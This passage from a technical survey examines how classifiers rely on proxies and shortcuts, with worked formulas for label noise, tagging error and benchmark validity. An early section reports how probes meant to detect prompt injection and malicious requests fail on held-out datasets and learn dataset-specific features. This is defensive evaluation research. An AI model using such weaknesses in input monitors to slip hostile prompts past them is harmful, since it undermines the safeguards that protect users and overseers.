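| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The largest gap is in the Jayavibhav data set, where half the prompts are malicious and recognizing the source therefore gives no clue to the label. The probe's 94.5% there must come from differences between prompts within the data set, and many of those differences don't help elsewhere. They could be proxies peculiar to that collection or reflect its compilers' own idea of an attack. The gap averaged 12.5 points across the five data sets with a real mixture of classes, so single-class sources are not the only problem.

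Part of the gap may come from differences in the scale of the scores. The probes flagged a prompt when its score passed 0.5, but the best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some held-out data sets to 0.73 for another. These differences also affect the pooled AUC, because a different probe scores each held-out data set. If one probe gives low scores to everything, the malicious prompts it scores can rank below harmless prompts scored by another probe, even if each probe ranks its own prompts perfectly. Computing the AUC within each data set avoids this problem, but is possible only where both classes are present. Under leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, these within-data-set AUCs ranged from 0.655 to 0.994, so the ranking was poor on some data sets.

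High scores on held-out data can also be misleading. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in the output of software tools, while the probe for the smallest model caught none. InjecAgent has no harmless prompts, so the Llama probe may have recognized the attacks or flagged anything in that unusual format.

The same test can be run on baselines that use only the cue. Demirkiran and Ernstberger built a lookup table that records whether each software tool usually appeared in safe or unsafe steps. Its F1 was 0.901 when training and test steps came from the same domains, such as banking or travel, and 0.495 when the test steps came from a domain left out of training. Only 17% of the steps use a tool that also occurs in another domain, so the table usually had no entry for the tool and its prediction was a guess. A guard that had only memorized tool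 names would fail in the same way.

### Which features depend on a single data set

Fomin also tried to identify the features behind the gap. For this, the probe used the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a very large set of features, only a few of them active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. If w is a feature's weight in the probe trained on everything, and w(−i) is its weight when training leaves out data set i, then the feature's coefficient retention is

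r = the smallest value of w(−i) / w over all data sets i.

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe. When data sets are left out one at a time, the weight stays above 1.8 in most cases but falls to 0.4 in one. The feature's retention is then 0.4 / 2.0 = 0.2, so its weight depends mostly on that one data set. A value near 1 means no single data set matters much, and a negative value means leaving one out reverses what the feature indicates.

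Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts for Llama, and 22 of 50 were for Gemma 3 27B. The share depends heavily on the cut-off, rising for Llama from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so checking only whether a feature correlates with the label would not have ruled them out.

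A feature with low retention depends on one source, but it may not be a proxy. Six of the flagged features depended on Mosscap, which supplies nearly all of the benchmark's attempts to extract a password. A feature that detects these attempts would have low retention because it would lose weight without Mosscap, even though it would be part of the true signal. A proxy that detects the system message and password, which are the same in every Mosscap prompt, would also have low retention.

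Deleting Llama's 14 flagged features barely changed performance on held-out data, with the average AUC across the mixed data sets falling from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these features cause the gap, and suggests that other features make up for their loss. Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap.

### Removing every known leak from ISOT

The same redundancy appears in the words of the ISOT articles. The name "Reuters" occurs in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. The corpus also contains thousands of duplicates, and in a random split, 19% of the test articles appear word for word in the training set. Verma's logistic regression, trained on the titles and bodies alone, reached an F1 of 0.9935. Removing the agency's name and the duplicates lowered the score by only 1.21 points, to 0.9814.

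The leaks may have mattered more than the small loss suggests, because the retrained classifier could still use other signs of the publisher. Its most predictive words included "said" and the names of weekdays, typical of agency reports, and "video", "featured" and "getty", which come from web pages and photo credits. Deleting the 1,000 words with the largest weights and retraining still left an F1 of 0.926. With only 543 training articles, F1 was 0.933. The publishers' styles differ in so many small ways that no list of forbidden words would remove the proxy.

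### New topics and a different class balance

Verma then trained classifiers on some subjects and tested them on others. The training set had real articles labeled "politicsNews" and fake ones from three subjects. The test set had real articles labeled "worldnews" and fake ones from the other three. The best linear classifier's F1 fell from 0.991 on a random split to 0.807 on this one.

But fake articles made up 46% of the random test set and only 12% of the new one, and F1 depends on this share. If a fraction π of the articles are fake,

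precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate).

The classifier caught 98.8% of the fakes in the random split and 95.0% of those on new topics. Its false-alarm rate, the share of real articles it flagged, rose from 0.6% to 5.5%. To correct for class balance, Verma discarded real articles at random until fakes made up 46% of the new test set, and the F1 on that set was 0.943. The table also includes results calculated from the error rates for the one combination Verma didn't measure, familiar topics with few fakes.

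| | 46% of articles fake | 12% of articles fake |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates on familiar topics | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Error rates on new topics | 0.943 | 0.807 |

Verma attributes most of the 18-point fall to class balance and a badly placed threshold, because matching the balance recovers most of it. The table shows that this attribution depends on which factor is changed first. Changing only the balance lowers the score by about 2 points, and changing only the error rates lowers it by about 5. The rest comes from changing both together, because when real articles outnumber fakes by seven to one, a false-alarm rate of 5.5% makes 30% of the flagged articles real. Reporting the recall and the false-alarm rate separately is clearer, since neither depends on the class balance.

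To measure how much worse the classifier separated the classes, without choosing a threshold, Verma used average precision, which is precision averaged over all levels of recall. It fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475. Average precision depends on class balance, although Verma treats it as independent. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) explains that precision changes with the balance at every threshold. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026) adds that a perfect ranking scores 1 at any balance, so rare positives lower the score only when the ranking has errors.

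The classifier still ranks articles less accurately on new topics. Its AUC, which doesn't depend on class balance, fell from 0.9995 to 0.9872. The scarcity of fakes alone can't explain the drop in average precision, because a test on later articles had only 11% fakes and an average precision of 0.9964. But the 5.2-point drop was measured with 12% of articles fake, and the same ranking errors would lower average precision less at the original balance.

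The topic test also leaves the main proxy in place, since every real article in both the training and test sets comes from Reuters. This may be why the classifier still ranked articles so well. Testing on later articles has the same weakness, because a publisher's style changes little from one year to the next.

The stronger model, DistilBERT (a compact version of BERT), lost more performance on new topics than the linear classifier. Its F1 was 0.999 on the random split, but on new topics its average precision fell by 12.9 points and its F1 was 0.689 even with the class balance matched. In all five training runs, its average precision on new topics was below the linear classifier's. At its normal threshold, it flagged about 77% of the real articles as fake. It may have learned to treat only US political news in the Reuters style as real. Validation on articles from the training subjects did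 not reveal the problem, since DistilBERT's F1 there was 0.9995.

Verma concludes that a more capable model exploits the shortcut more efficiently. The result fits that conclusion, but it comes from one model with one training recipe. DistilBERT also received the punctuation and digits, which Verma had removed for the linear classifier. Verma argues that the richer text could only help DistilBERT, but it also contains more traces of each publisher's style.

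For a test without Reuters, Verma applied the classifiers to LIAR, a collection of short political statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Their AUCs were between 0.54 and 0.57, where guessing gives 0.50, and none was as accurate as always answering "real". What they had learned from ISOT was little help. However, LIAR's statements average 18 words, compared with about 400 for ISOT's articles, and its labels record a fact-checker's verdict rather than the publisher. Without a classifier trained on LIAR for comparison, it's also unclear how well anyone could judge these statements from their wording alone.

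### Harder examples, other labeling rules and missing signals

A classifier may score lower on a new source because that source is harder. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, check this by training a second classifier on the new source. Suppose the original classifier scores 90 on its own source and 75 on the new one, where the second classifier scores 80. The "source drop" is 90 − 75 = 15 points, but the "target drop" is only 80 − 75 = 5. The other 10 points are the difference between the classifiers' scores on the sources they were trained on (90 − 80), which suggests that the new source is harder. If the second classifier had scored 70, the original would have beaten it on the new source despite losing 15 points.

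Calderon and colleagues examined more than 14,000 combinations of model and shift and found that large source drops often occurred because the new source was harder. For fine-tuned models on natural language inference, the difference in difficulty accounted for 83% of the variance in source drops, compared with 34% in sentiment analysis. Some of this relationship is automatic, because the source drop equals the target drop plus the difference in difficulty.

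The target drop has its own bias, because a classifier trained on the new source can learn that source's proxies, which raises the standard of comparison. The original classifier may then seem deficient for lacking proxies that it should not have learned. The same bias can affect the table of prompt data sets above. The table compares probes on nearly the same material, which largely rules out difficulty and class balance as explanations, but the probes trained on a data set could also learn its quirks.

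Another way to check whether the test texts are too hard to classify is to try a classifier trained on neither source. In *Self-Train, Then Buy*, Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) trained BERT on one of three hate-speech data sets and tested it on another. Its AUC averaged 0.672 over the six possible pairs of training and test sets. They also tested Llama 3 8B by simply asking it whether each text was hateful, and its AUC averaged 0.874 on the same tests, so the texts were not too hard to classify.

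BERT may have failed partly because the data sets define hate differently. *xList-Hate* (2026) reports that earlier work attributes poor transfer to both varying definitions and shortcuts. In Shubeli and colleagues' version of the Davidson data set, a tweet that most annotators called merely offensive counts as hateful if at least one annotator called it hateful. Such tweets make up about 70% of the hateful class. In HateXplain, a post counts as hateful only if a majority of annotators said so. A classifier that applied one rule perfectly could therefore still be marked wrong on some posts labeled under the other.

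To check for this, people can relabel a sample from the new source under the old source's rule and score the classifier again. *Digital Guardians* (2025) describes a second round of annotation that changed 201 of 1,592 labels on German newspaper comments, enough to move a classifier's accuracy by up to 13 points. Developers could instead put each data set's definition in the prompt, but *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) warns that a definition that always appears with the same data set becomes a sign of that data set.

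Training on examples from the new source is a less specific check. When Shubeli and colleagues trained BERT on labels from Llama and 2,000 human labels from the new data set, its average AUC rose to 0.914. BERT had clearly been missing something, but it could have used the human labels to learn the data set's definition of hate, new forms of hate, or proxies specific to that data set.

The original training data may also have lacked some true signals. A detector that has never seen an attack hidden in a tool's output may miss one without relying on any proxy. Fomin tested the role of related examples by holding out whole categories. Probes caught 71% of the direct harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench when Fomin left these data sets out of training one at a time, and 45% when he left out both. Training on one data set evidently helps probes detect requests in the other. The probes may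 be learning the content of harmful requests, but they may also be learning their form, since Wang and colleagues found that similar probes flagged harmless prompts written in the form of these two data sets. Adding harmful and harmless requests that share a different form would help separate the two explanations.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a way to divide a drop among several causes at once. They compare both sources with a "shared" set, made up of the kinds of example that are common in each. If E is the classifier's error rate, the total increase is

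[E(old, shared) − E(old, all)] + [E(new, shared) − E(old, shared)] + [E(new, all) − E(new, shared)].

The first bracket is large if the new source has more of the familiar examples that the classifier already found hard. The second is large if similar examples have different labels in the two sources, for instance because the labeling rules differ. The third covers kinds of example that were rare or absent in training. When the true signal determines the label, most failures caused by a proxy fall in the third bracket, because conflict cases are rare in the training data. Failures on new kinds of attack also fall there, so the method can't separate these two causes. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a similar division, along with a search for the subgroups with the largest losses.

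The method also needs the sources to overlap. Cai and colleagues build the shared set by training a classifier to tell the sources apart and weighting each old example by its predicted probability of being new. An example with a 99% predicted probability of being old gets a weight of 0.01. When sources are as easy to recognize as the prompt data sets were, nearly every example gets a tiny weight, and the estimates depend on the few that could plausibly have come from either source.

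## When nobody knows how noisy the proxy is

Tests on conflict cases depend on two rates that researchers often don't know, the proxy noise and the tagging error. If researchers don't know the proxy noise, they can't tell whether a classifier relies on the proxy more than its training data justified. Tagging error is how often the person or program marking the proxy in each example gets it wrong, and it distorts the measurement of reliance. Both problems remain after a person or an automated search has named the proxy.

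### A well-fitted classifier and an over-reliant one

Suppose two classifiers always follow the proxy, and the proxy noise was 5% in one classifier's training data and 20% in the other's. Suppose also that a classifier could read the true signal correctly 85% of the time, as in the worked example. The best predictor follows the proxy until the noise passes 15%, so the first classifier has learned the best rule for its training data. The second is over-reliant on the proxy, because it gets 80% accuracy in distribution when 85% was possible. Both classifiers score 50% when the proxy is randomised, so the randomised split alone can't show which one is over-reliant.

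The two cases need different fixes. A better training method might correct over-reliance on the proxy using the same data, but a classifier that already fits its data well needs either data in which the proxy and the label are less correlated or a signal that is easier to read.

Telling the two apart requires the same figures as the log-odds rule, chiefly the proxy noise and the accuracy of the signal without the proxy. With these figures, researchers can subtract the best predictor's reliance on the proxy from the classifier's, as Hermann and colleagues did with artificial data. With real data, researchers can recognize an in-distribution score of 80% as poor only if they know that 85% was possible.

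### Label errors

The obvious way to estimate proxy noise is to count how often the proxy and the label disagree in the training data. But some of the recorded labels are wrong. Let q now be the rate at which the proxy disagrees with the correct label, and suppose annotators make mistakes at a rate e, regardless of the proxy. The observed disagreement is

q × (1 − e) + (1 − q) × e.

If both rates are 5%, the observed disagreement is 9.5%. A perfect proxy with 9.5% label errors would give the same figure.

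An error of this size can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the proxy is wrong 12% of the time, and experts using carefully checked labels find that the signal is wrong 15% of the time. The best predictor follows the proxy because it is more accurate. But if 5% of the recorded labels are wrong, the proxy disagrees with 15.8% of them, and comparing that figure with the experts' 15% would make the signal seem more accurate. The signal would disagree with 18.5% of the same recorded labels, so the comparison works only if both figures use the same labels.

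Annotators who rely on the proxy themselves cause the opposite error. If they follow it in half of the cases where it conflicts with the true label and make no other mistakes, 5% proxy noise looks like 2.5%. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) discusses a health care model that predicted patients' medical spending as a stand-in for their need for care. It predicted spending well for all groups, but Black patients had more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score. A test against recorded spending would not show this difference. Similarly, a toxicity filter that flags harmless mentions of a group is scored as correct wherever the annotators made the same mistake.

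Label errors also create false conflict cases, in which the proxy disagrees with the recorded label but agrees with the true one. With 5% proxy noise and 5% label errors, half of the apparent conflict cases are false. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (2022) proposes using a model's uncertainty to find examples free of the proxy when labels are noisy. A simpler check is to have experts relabel a random sample. About 1,800 examples are enough to estimate a 5% rate to within one percentage point, if the experts label them correctly and can identify the proxy.

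### What tagging error does to a test

Suppose 5% of 10,000 correctly labeled examples are conflict cases, so 500 are conflicts and 9,500 are aligned. A tagger that errs 5% of the time correctly identifies 475 of the conflicts, but also mistakes 475 aligned cases for conflicts. Half of the tagged conflicts are therefore aligned. A classifier that always follows the proxy gets those right, so it scores 50% on the tagged conflicts instead of 0%.

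The table shows how this changes with the tagging error when 5% of cases are true conflicts.

| Tagging error | Tagged conflicts that are real | Proxy follower's score on them | Signal reader's score on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 85% |
| 1% | 84% | 16% | 85% |
| 5% | 50% | 50% | 85% |
| 10% | 32% | 68% | 85% |
| 20% | 17% | 83% | 85% |

With 20% tagging error, the test barely distinguishes a classifier that uses only the proxy from one that ignores it.

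Selecting equal numbers of cases tagged as aligned and cases tagged as conflicts doesn't solve the problem. At 5% tagging error, only about 25% of the selected cases are true conflicts, so the proxy follower scores about 75% instead of 50%. In *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) derive the same contamination for training sets balanced using tags. They prove, in a simplified model, that the benefit of balancing shrinks as tagging error rises and disappears at 50%. They also cite research in which up to 40% of people's image labels were wrong, and expect tags to be about as noisy. Programs can be inaccurate too. The one Borah and colleagues used to mask names missed more than half of them.

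Tagging error does less damage when the proxy is common. Suppose half of the texts with each label mention a social group, and a classifier gives harmless texts an average toxicity score of 0.50 when they mention one and 0.10 when they don't. The true gap is 0.40. If the tagger errs 15% of the time, the texts it tags as mentioning a group average 0.85 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.44, and the others average 0.16. The measured gap is 0.28. In general, when the proxy is balanced within each label and the tagger errs at the same rate r in both directions,

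measured gap = (1 − 2r) × true gap.

Researchers who know r can divide the measured gap by 1 − 2r to recover the true gap. The correction is different for an unbalanced proxy. If only 10% of the harmless texts mentioned a group, the same tagger would produce a measured gap of about 0.15, because most of the texts it tagged would not mention one.

*Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020) reports a similar result for studies of how a property of a text, such as politeness, affects readers. If a classifier's guesses stand in for the politeness readers perceive, and the analysis adjusts for confounding features of the text, the estimated effect is the true effect minus a term for measurement error.

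### Estimating tagging error from agreement

Without a trustworthy checker, researchers can compare two taggers. If both err at the rate r and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − r)² + r².

At r = 0.15, they agree 74.5% of the time. We can also work backward from the agreement rate, since 1 − 2r = √(2 × agreement − 1). Here that is √0.49 = 0.7, so the measured gap of 0.28 corresponds to a true gap of 0.28 / 0.7 = 0.40.

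If the two error rates differ, their agreement can't determine both, since

2 × agreement − 1 = (1 − 2r₁) × (1 − 2r₂).

Two taggers that each err 15% of the time agree exactly as often as two that err 1% and 25% of the time. A third independent tagger adds two more agreement rates, so there are three equations for three unknown error rates. Taggers may also miss the proxy more often than they falsely detect it, which gives each tagger two error rates. Three taggers can produce eight patterns of tags, whose shares give seven independent numbers, just enough to find the six error rates and the proxy's frequency.

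Two taggers can be enough if researchers want only the gap in the classifier's output. With a balanced proxy, if the gap is G₁ according to one tagger and G₂ according to the other,

(true gap)² = G₁ × G₂ / (2 × agreement − 1).

The taggers with 1% and 25% error would show gaps of 0.392 and 0.20, and the formula gives 0.0784 / 0.49 = 0.16, which is 0.40 squared. The formula works because the classifier's output serves as a third measurement, as long as tagging errors are unrelated to it. Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen prove a related result for a hidden variable that influences both a treatment and its outcome in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (2016). Two independent measurements of the hidden variable can determine the treatment's effect even when their error rates are unknown.

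Shared errors make taggers look more accurate than they are. Suppose two taggers each err 15% of the time, but 10 of those 15 percentage points come from texts that mislead both, such as ones with misspelled names. They then agree 90.6% of the time, and the formula for equal, independent errors gives an r of 5%. The corrected gap is 0.31 instead of 0.40. Two language models trained on similar text could easily share errors, and adding a third such model wouldn't help.

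### Errors that exaggerate the gap

All these corrections assume that tagging errors are unrelated to the classifier's output. Research on lending shows what can happen when they are related. US law bars lenders from asking applicants for credit cards or car loans about their race, so regulators have inferred it from surnames and addresses. One such analysis supported a $98 million case against a car lender, but critics argued that the method exaggerated disparities.

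Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, explain how this can happen with an invented example. A rich neighborhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor one has 30 from group A and 70 from group B. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighborhood and nobody in the poor one, so the approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B, a gap of 40 points. An analyst who assigns everyone to their neighborhood's majority group measures a gap of 100 points. The analyst is wrong about 30% of the people, so the formula for unrelated errors predicts a gap of only 16 points. The formula fails because the errors are related to approval. Every member of group B misassigned to group A was approved, and every member of group A misassigned to group B was rejected.

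The same thing could happen with a tagger that identifies a dialect partly by its swear words. A toxicity classifier that responds to swearing would then seem to respond to the dialect, even if it ignored the dialect's other features.

Chen and colleagues suggest weighting each person by the probability of belonging to each group, instead of assigning everyone to the most likely one. In the example, each person in the rich neighborhood counts as 0.7 of a member of group A and 0.3 of a member of group B, and the measured gap is exactly 40 points. But weighting is biased if the lender treats the two groups differently within a neighborhood. In a second example, the lender approves members of group B at a rate 10 points higher than their neighbors in group A, and the true gap is 10 points. Majority assignment estimates the gap at 46 points, and weighting estimates it at about 18.

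Chen and colleagues also tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications for which the applicants' race was known. When race was inferred from location alone, assigning people to groups overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them. The overstatement tended to grow when the analysts required more certainty before assigning anyone, and a 90% threshold also excluded 63% of the applicants. The bias was smaller at a 50% threshold, but they warn against relying on this because two opposing biases happened to offset each other.

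Weighting has an advantage for content classifiers because their output depends only on the content. Items with the same content get the same output whatever their true group, so weighting is unbiased if the tagger's probabilities are correct given everything the classifier reads. This could help with attributes of the writer, such as native language. However, the probabilities must be correct for each kind of text, and those of a tagger that is right on average may not be.

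Without such an assumption, even unlimited data may not determine the gap. Suppose a tool that uses only a text's source correctly estimates that 70% of the texts from one source have the proxy, and a classifier flags half of the texts from that source. The texts that are both flagged and have the proxy could be anywhere from 20% to 50% of the source's texts. If they are 20%, the classifier flags 29% of the texts with the proxy and all of those without it. If they are 50%, it flags 71% of the texts with the proxy and none of those without it.

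Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, prove that this ambiguity generally arises unless the information used for tagging perfectly predicts either the group or the outcomes. They recommend reporting the full range of gaps consistent with the data. That range was wide in a lending example, where they inferred race from location or income, but narrow in a medical example with highly informative genetic data.

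### How much protection a noisy measurement gives

Researchers may also want to train a model with a noisy measurement to protect it against changes in the quantity being measured. Oberst, Thams and colleagues work out how much protection this gives a linear model that predicts a number in *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021).

In their setup, a hidden quantity A influences both the features and the target, and its distribution may change after training. For example, A might be the hostility of an online forum, which affects both the words people use and how toxic their comments are. In the simplest case, A has mean 0 and variance 1 during training. Nobody records A, but researchers have a noisy measurement of it,

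W = β × A + noise,

where the noise is independent of everything else. Oberst and colleagues call W a proxy, but in the terms used here it is a tag.

Because every relationship is linear, the error of a linear predictor is b × A plus a remainder unrelated to A, where b depends on the predictor. If the average of A² later rises from 1 to 1 + λ, the mean squared error becomes

training error + λ × b².

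The predictor that minimises this sum has the lowest worst-case error over all shifts up to that size. If researchers can observe A, they can calculate b², which is the part of the squared error that A explains. The part that W explains is only ρ × b², where

ρ = β² / (β² + noise variance)

is the share of W's variance that comes from A. Using W in place of A therefore gives protection only up to 1 + λρ. With λ = 5 and ρ = 0.4, the guarantee covers an average A² of up to 3 instead of 6.

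If researchers knew ρ, they could compensate by using λ/ρ instead of λ. But the data don't determine ρ. A weak correlation between W and the features could mean that W is accurate and A has little influence, or that W is mostly noise and A has a lot. Oberst and colleagues give an example with one feature X, a target Y and the measurement W, each with a variance of 9. The covariances are 3 between X and Y, 1 between X and W, and 2 between Y and W. Every value of ρ from 0.06 to 1 fits these figures. Raising A by one unit raises X by 0.33 if ρ is 1 and by 1.36 if ρ is 0.06. With λ = 5, the guarantee might extend to 6 if ρ is 1, or only to 1.3 if ρ is 0.06. Collecting more data would make the estimated variances and covariances more precise, but it wouldn't narrow the range of ρ.

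Guessing ρ too high can give false confidence. If researchers assume 0.4 and the true value is 0.2, the compensated formula includes only half of the extra error, so it understates the worst case. The paper calls its estimate "too conservative" when the true value is below the assumed one, but its theorem implies that the estimate is not conservative enough.

A second measurement Z with independent noise restores the full guarantee. If R is the predictor's error, then

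cov(R, W) × cov(R, Z) / cov(W, Z) = b².

The noise cancels because it doesn't contribute to the covariance between any two different variables. The same calculation recovers the true gap from two taggers. It requires both measurements to respond to every way A can vary. If one tool detects a forum's spelling habits and another detects its choice of topics, neither can be used to estimate how noisy the other is.

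One measurement is enough to check for complete invariance, because W explains none of the error if and only if A explains none. Similarly, independent tagging errors shrink a gap in the classifier's output but can't create one.

In simulations, the second measurement helped more as the noise grew. It made little difference in a test on real data, where there was little noise to correct. Oberst and colleagues predicted air pollution in five Chinese cities during a season left out of training. They used temperature as the measurement and made two noisier copies of it, with temperature accounting for 90% of each copy's variance. In the nine cases where their selection procedure chose any protection, the average error was 0.537 for ordinary regression and 0.531 for the protected models, whether those models used the original temperature, one noisy copy or both.

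The guarantees apply only to linear models with squared error, and only when no other variable in the model influences A, so they don't cover a shift in a feature that the label produces. Still, the example with ρ shows that one noisy measurement can leave the size of a guarantee unknown even in a very simple setting.

### One measurement with a known error

A single measurement can be enough if researchers know its error. Vollmer, Pfister and Weichwald (2026), in *Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable*, consider the effect of a treatment on an outcome when a hidden variable influences both. They prove that one noisy measurement of the hidden variable is enough to determine the effect, under several conditions:

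- Researchers know how the measurement is distributed for each value of the hidden variable.
- Given the hidden variable, the measurement's errors are unrelated to the treatment and the outcome.
- If the hidden variable is a category, the table showing the probability of each measurement for each true category has full column rank, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others.
- If the hidden variable is continuous, the measurement has at least as many dimensions, and equals a function of the hidden variable plus independent noise. The function never gives the same result for two different values, and the Fourier transform of the noise's density is never zero.

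For a tagger that marks the proxy as present or absent and errs equally often in both directions, the rank condition holds unless the error rate r is 50%, when the tags carry no information. Dividing a gap by 1 − 2r is a simple case of reversing a known error. The Fourier condition is the equivalent for continuous measurements. A Fourier transform describes a distribution as a combination of waves, and adding noise multiplies the strength of each wave by a factor. A wave multiplied by zero can't be recovered, so the condition requires every factor to be nonzero. Normal noise satisfies it, but uniform noise doesn't because some of its factors are zero.

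This result assumes knowledge of the error, so it is compatible with Oberst and colleagues' finding that the data can't always supply that knowledge. Sometimes the error distribution is already known, as when the US Census Bureau adds noise to protect privacy. In other cases, researchers can measure the error separately. In an experiment with lights and sensors, Vollmer and colleagues set the hidden variable to zero and recorded how much the measurement still varied. Even with strong noise, this gave estimates close to those they got by using the hidden variable itself. Their estimates were less accurate when they instead estimated the amount of noise from the main data.

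Researchers could estimate a tagger's error rate by running it on texts in which they have set the proxy themselves. The estimate may be too low, though, because an inserted proxy may be easier to recognise than a natural one.

### Setting the proxy deliberately

Researchers who set the proxy in the test don't need a tagger. If the edits work as intended, they know the proxy's value in every example and can measure the gap in the classifier's output directly. Assigning the proxy at random also prevents the problem in the lending examples, because texts with and without the proxy don't differ systematically in other ways.

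But a randomised split has 50% conflict cases whatever their share was in the training data. It therefore doesn't reveal the proxy noise, and can't distinguish a well-fitted classifier from an over-reliant one. To estimate proxy noise, researchers have to return to the training data, where tagging errors and label errors both matter. If t is the share of training examples in which the tag disagrees with the recorded label, and all the errors are independent,

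1 − 2t = (1 − 2q) × (1 − 2r) × (1 − 2e).

When proxy noise, tagging error and label error are all 5%, t is 13.6%. Researchers who knew the tagging and label error rates could solve for the proxy noise, but small mistakes in those rates would noticeably change the result. If they assumed both rates were 4%, they would estimate the proxy noise at 6.9%, and if they assumed both were 6%, they would estimate it at 2.9%.

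The in-distribution score offers another rough estimate. If a classifier's accuracy is A on aligned cases and C on conflict cases in the randomised test, and S in distribution, the formula for in-distribution accuracy gives

q = (A − S) / (A − C).

The mixed classifier in the worked example scores 92.5% on aligned cases, 42.5% on conflict cases and 90% in distribution. From these scores, the formula correctly estimates the proxy's noise rate at 5%. This assumes that natural conflict cases are as hard as the ones researchers create. The estimate is also sensitive to error, since overestimating accuracy on aligned cases by one point would raise it to 6.9%. If a classifier ignores the proxy, its accuracy is the same on aligned and conflict cases, and the formula gives no answer.

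## Whether different tests of reliance agree

A low score on a decoupled split may have causes other than reliance on the proxy, such as unusually hard conflict cases, even when researchers can mark the proxy perfectly. If the scores mostly measure reliance on it, different decoupled splits should favor the same training methods. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) checked whether they do.

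### Benchmarks that rank training methods differently

Bell and colleagues began with published worst-group accuracies for a range of training methods, most of them designed to reduce reliance on proxies. Results on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with results on CelebA. They were negatively correlated with results on NICO++, a set of photographs of common objects, plants and animals in which the setting, such as grass or water, is the proxy. DFR, the best method on Waterbirds, was the second worst on NICO++. Worst-group accuracy averaged 78.4% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on NICO++, with a similar spread among methods, so the methods hadn't simply reached the maximum on either benchmark. The exact rankings are fragile, though, since LISA did best on Waterbirds in Bell and colleagues' own runs.

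They propose three requirements for a valid benchmark:

- **Failure of ordinary training:** a model trained in the usual way should be much less accurate in some groups than in others.
- **Discriminative power:** different training methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
- **Convergent validity:** the benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and less as dissimilar ones do.

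To decide which benchmarks are similar, they measure how much harder the proxy makes each task. They train one model in the ordinary way and another with extra weight on examples from small groups, which discourages it from using the proxy. For the test group that the models handle worst, they then calculate

K = log(probability of the correct labels under the reweighted model / their probability under the ordinary model).

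K is high when discouraging the proxy helps this group a lot. Bell and colleagues tested K on altered versions of Waterbirds. It rose when they strengthened the correlation or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. It became less informative when they mislabeled the backgrounds, so tagging error distorts K too.

The table gives spreads as standard deviations in percentage points. The last column shows how steeply a benchmark's agreement with the others falls as the difference between their K values grows, so higher values are better.

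| Benchmark | Task | Proxy | K | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land bird or water bird | Land or water background | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | The same | Urban or rural background | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-ray with or without a medical finding | Patient's race and gender | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
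| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Group named | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| CMNIST | Handwritten digits | Color | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Indoors or outdoors | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | Nine broad classes of object | Background | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| AvP | Animal or plant | Asia or Europe | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI | Language inference | Negation words | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

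Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNetBG meets none of the requirements, and that MultiNLI (the MNLI data described earlier) and AvP lack convergent validity. ImageNetBG may fail because the version they used has no background tags, so its groups are just the object classes. They built AvP as a check, with a proxy that models can hardly detect. The other benchmarks in the table pass, although the cut-offs are loose. MetaShift and AvP have enough discriminative power at 3.0 points, but ImageNetBG, at 2.2, does not.

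The conclusions about text benchmarks are the least secure. CivilComments and MultiNLI are the only two, and one other text benchmark isn't enough to fit a trend, so the convergent validity of each must depend on comparisons with image benchmarks. But Bell and colleagues say that K can't be compared between text and image models. The high figures for Waterbirds and Citybirds are also partly to be expected, since Citybirds is a copy of Waterbirds with new backgrounds.

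K helps explain the conflict between Waterbirds and NICO++. NICO++ has a K of −0.47, which means that discouraging use of the proxy made the worst group's results worse. Something other than the proxy probably makes that benchmark hard, so a method that reduces reliance on the proxy won't necessarily do well on it.

Bell and colleagues recommend choosing the training method that does best on the benchmark whose K is closest to that of one's own data. In eight trials, this gave worst-group accuracy only about 0.3 points higher on average than choosing the method that did best across all the benchmarks.

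### Shifts too mild to expose a shortcut

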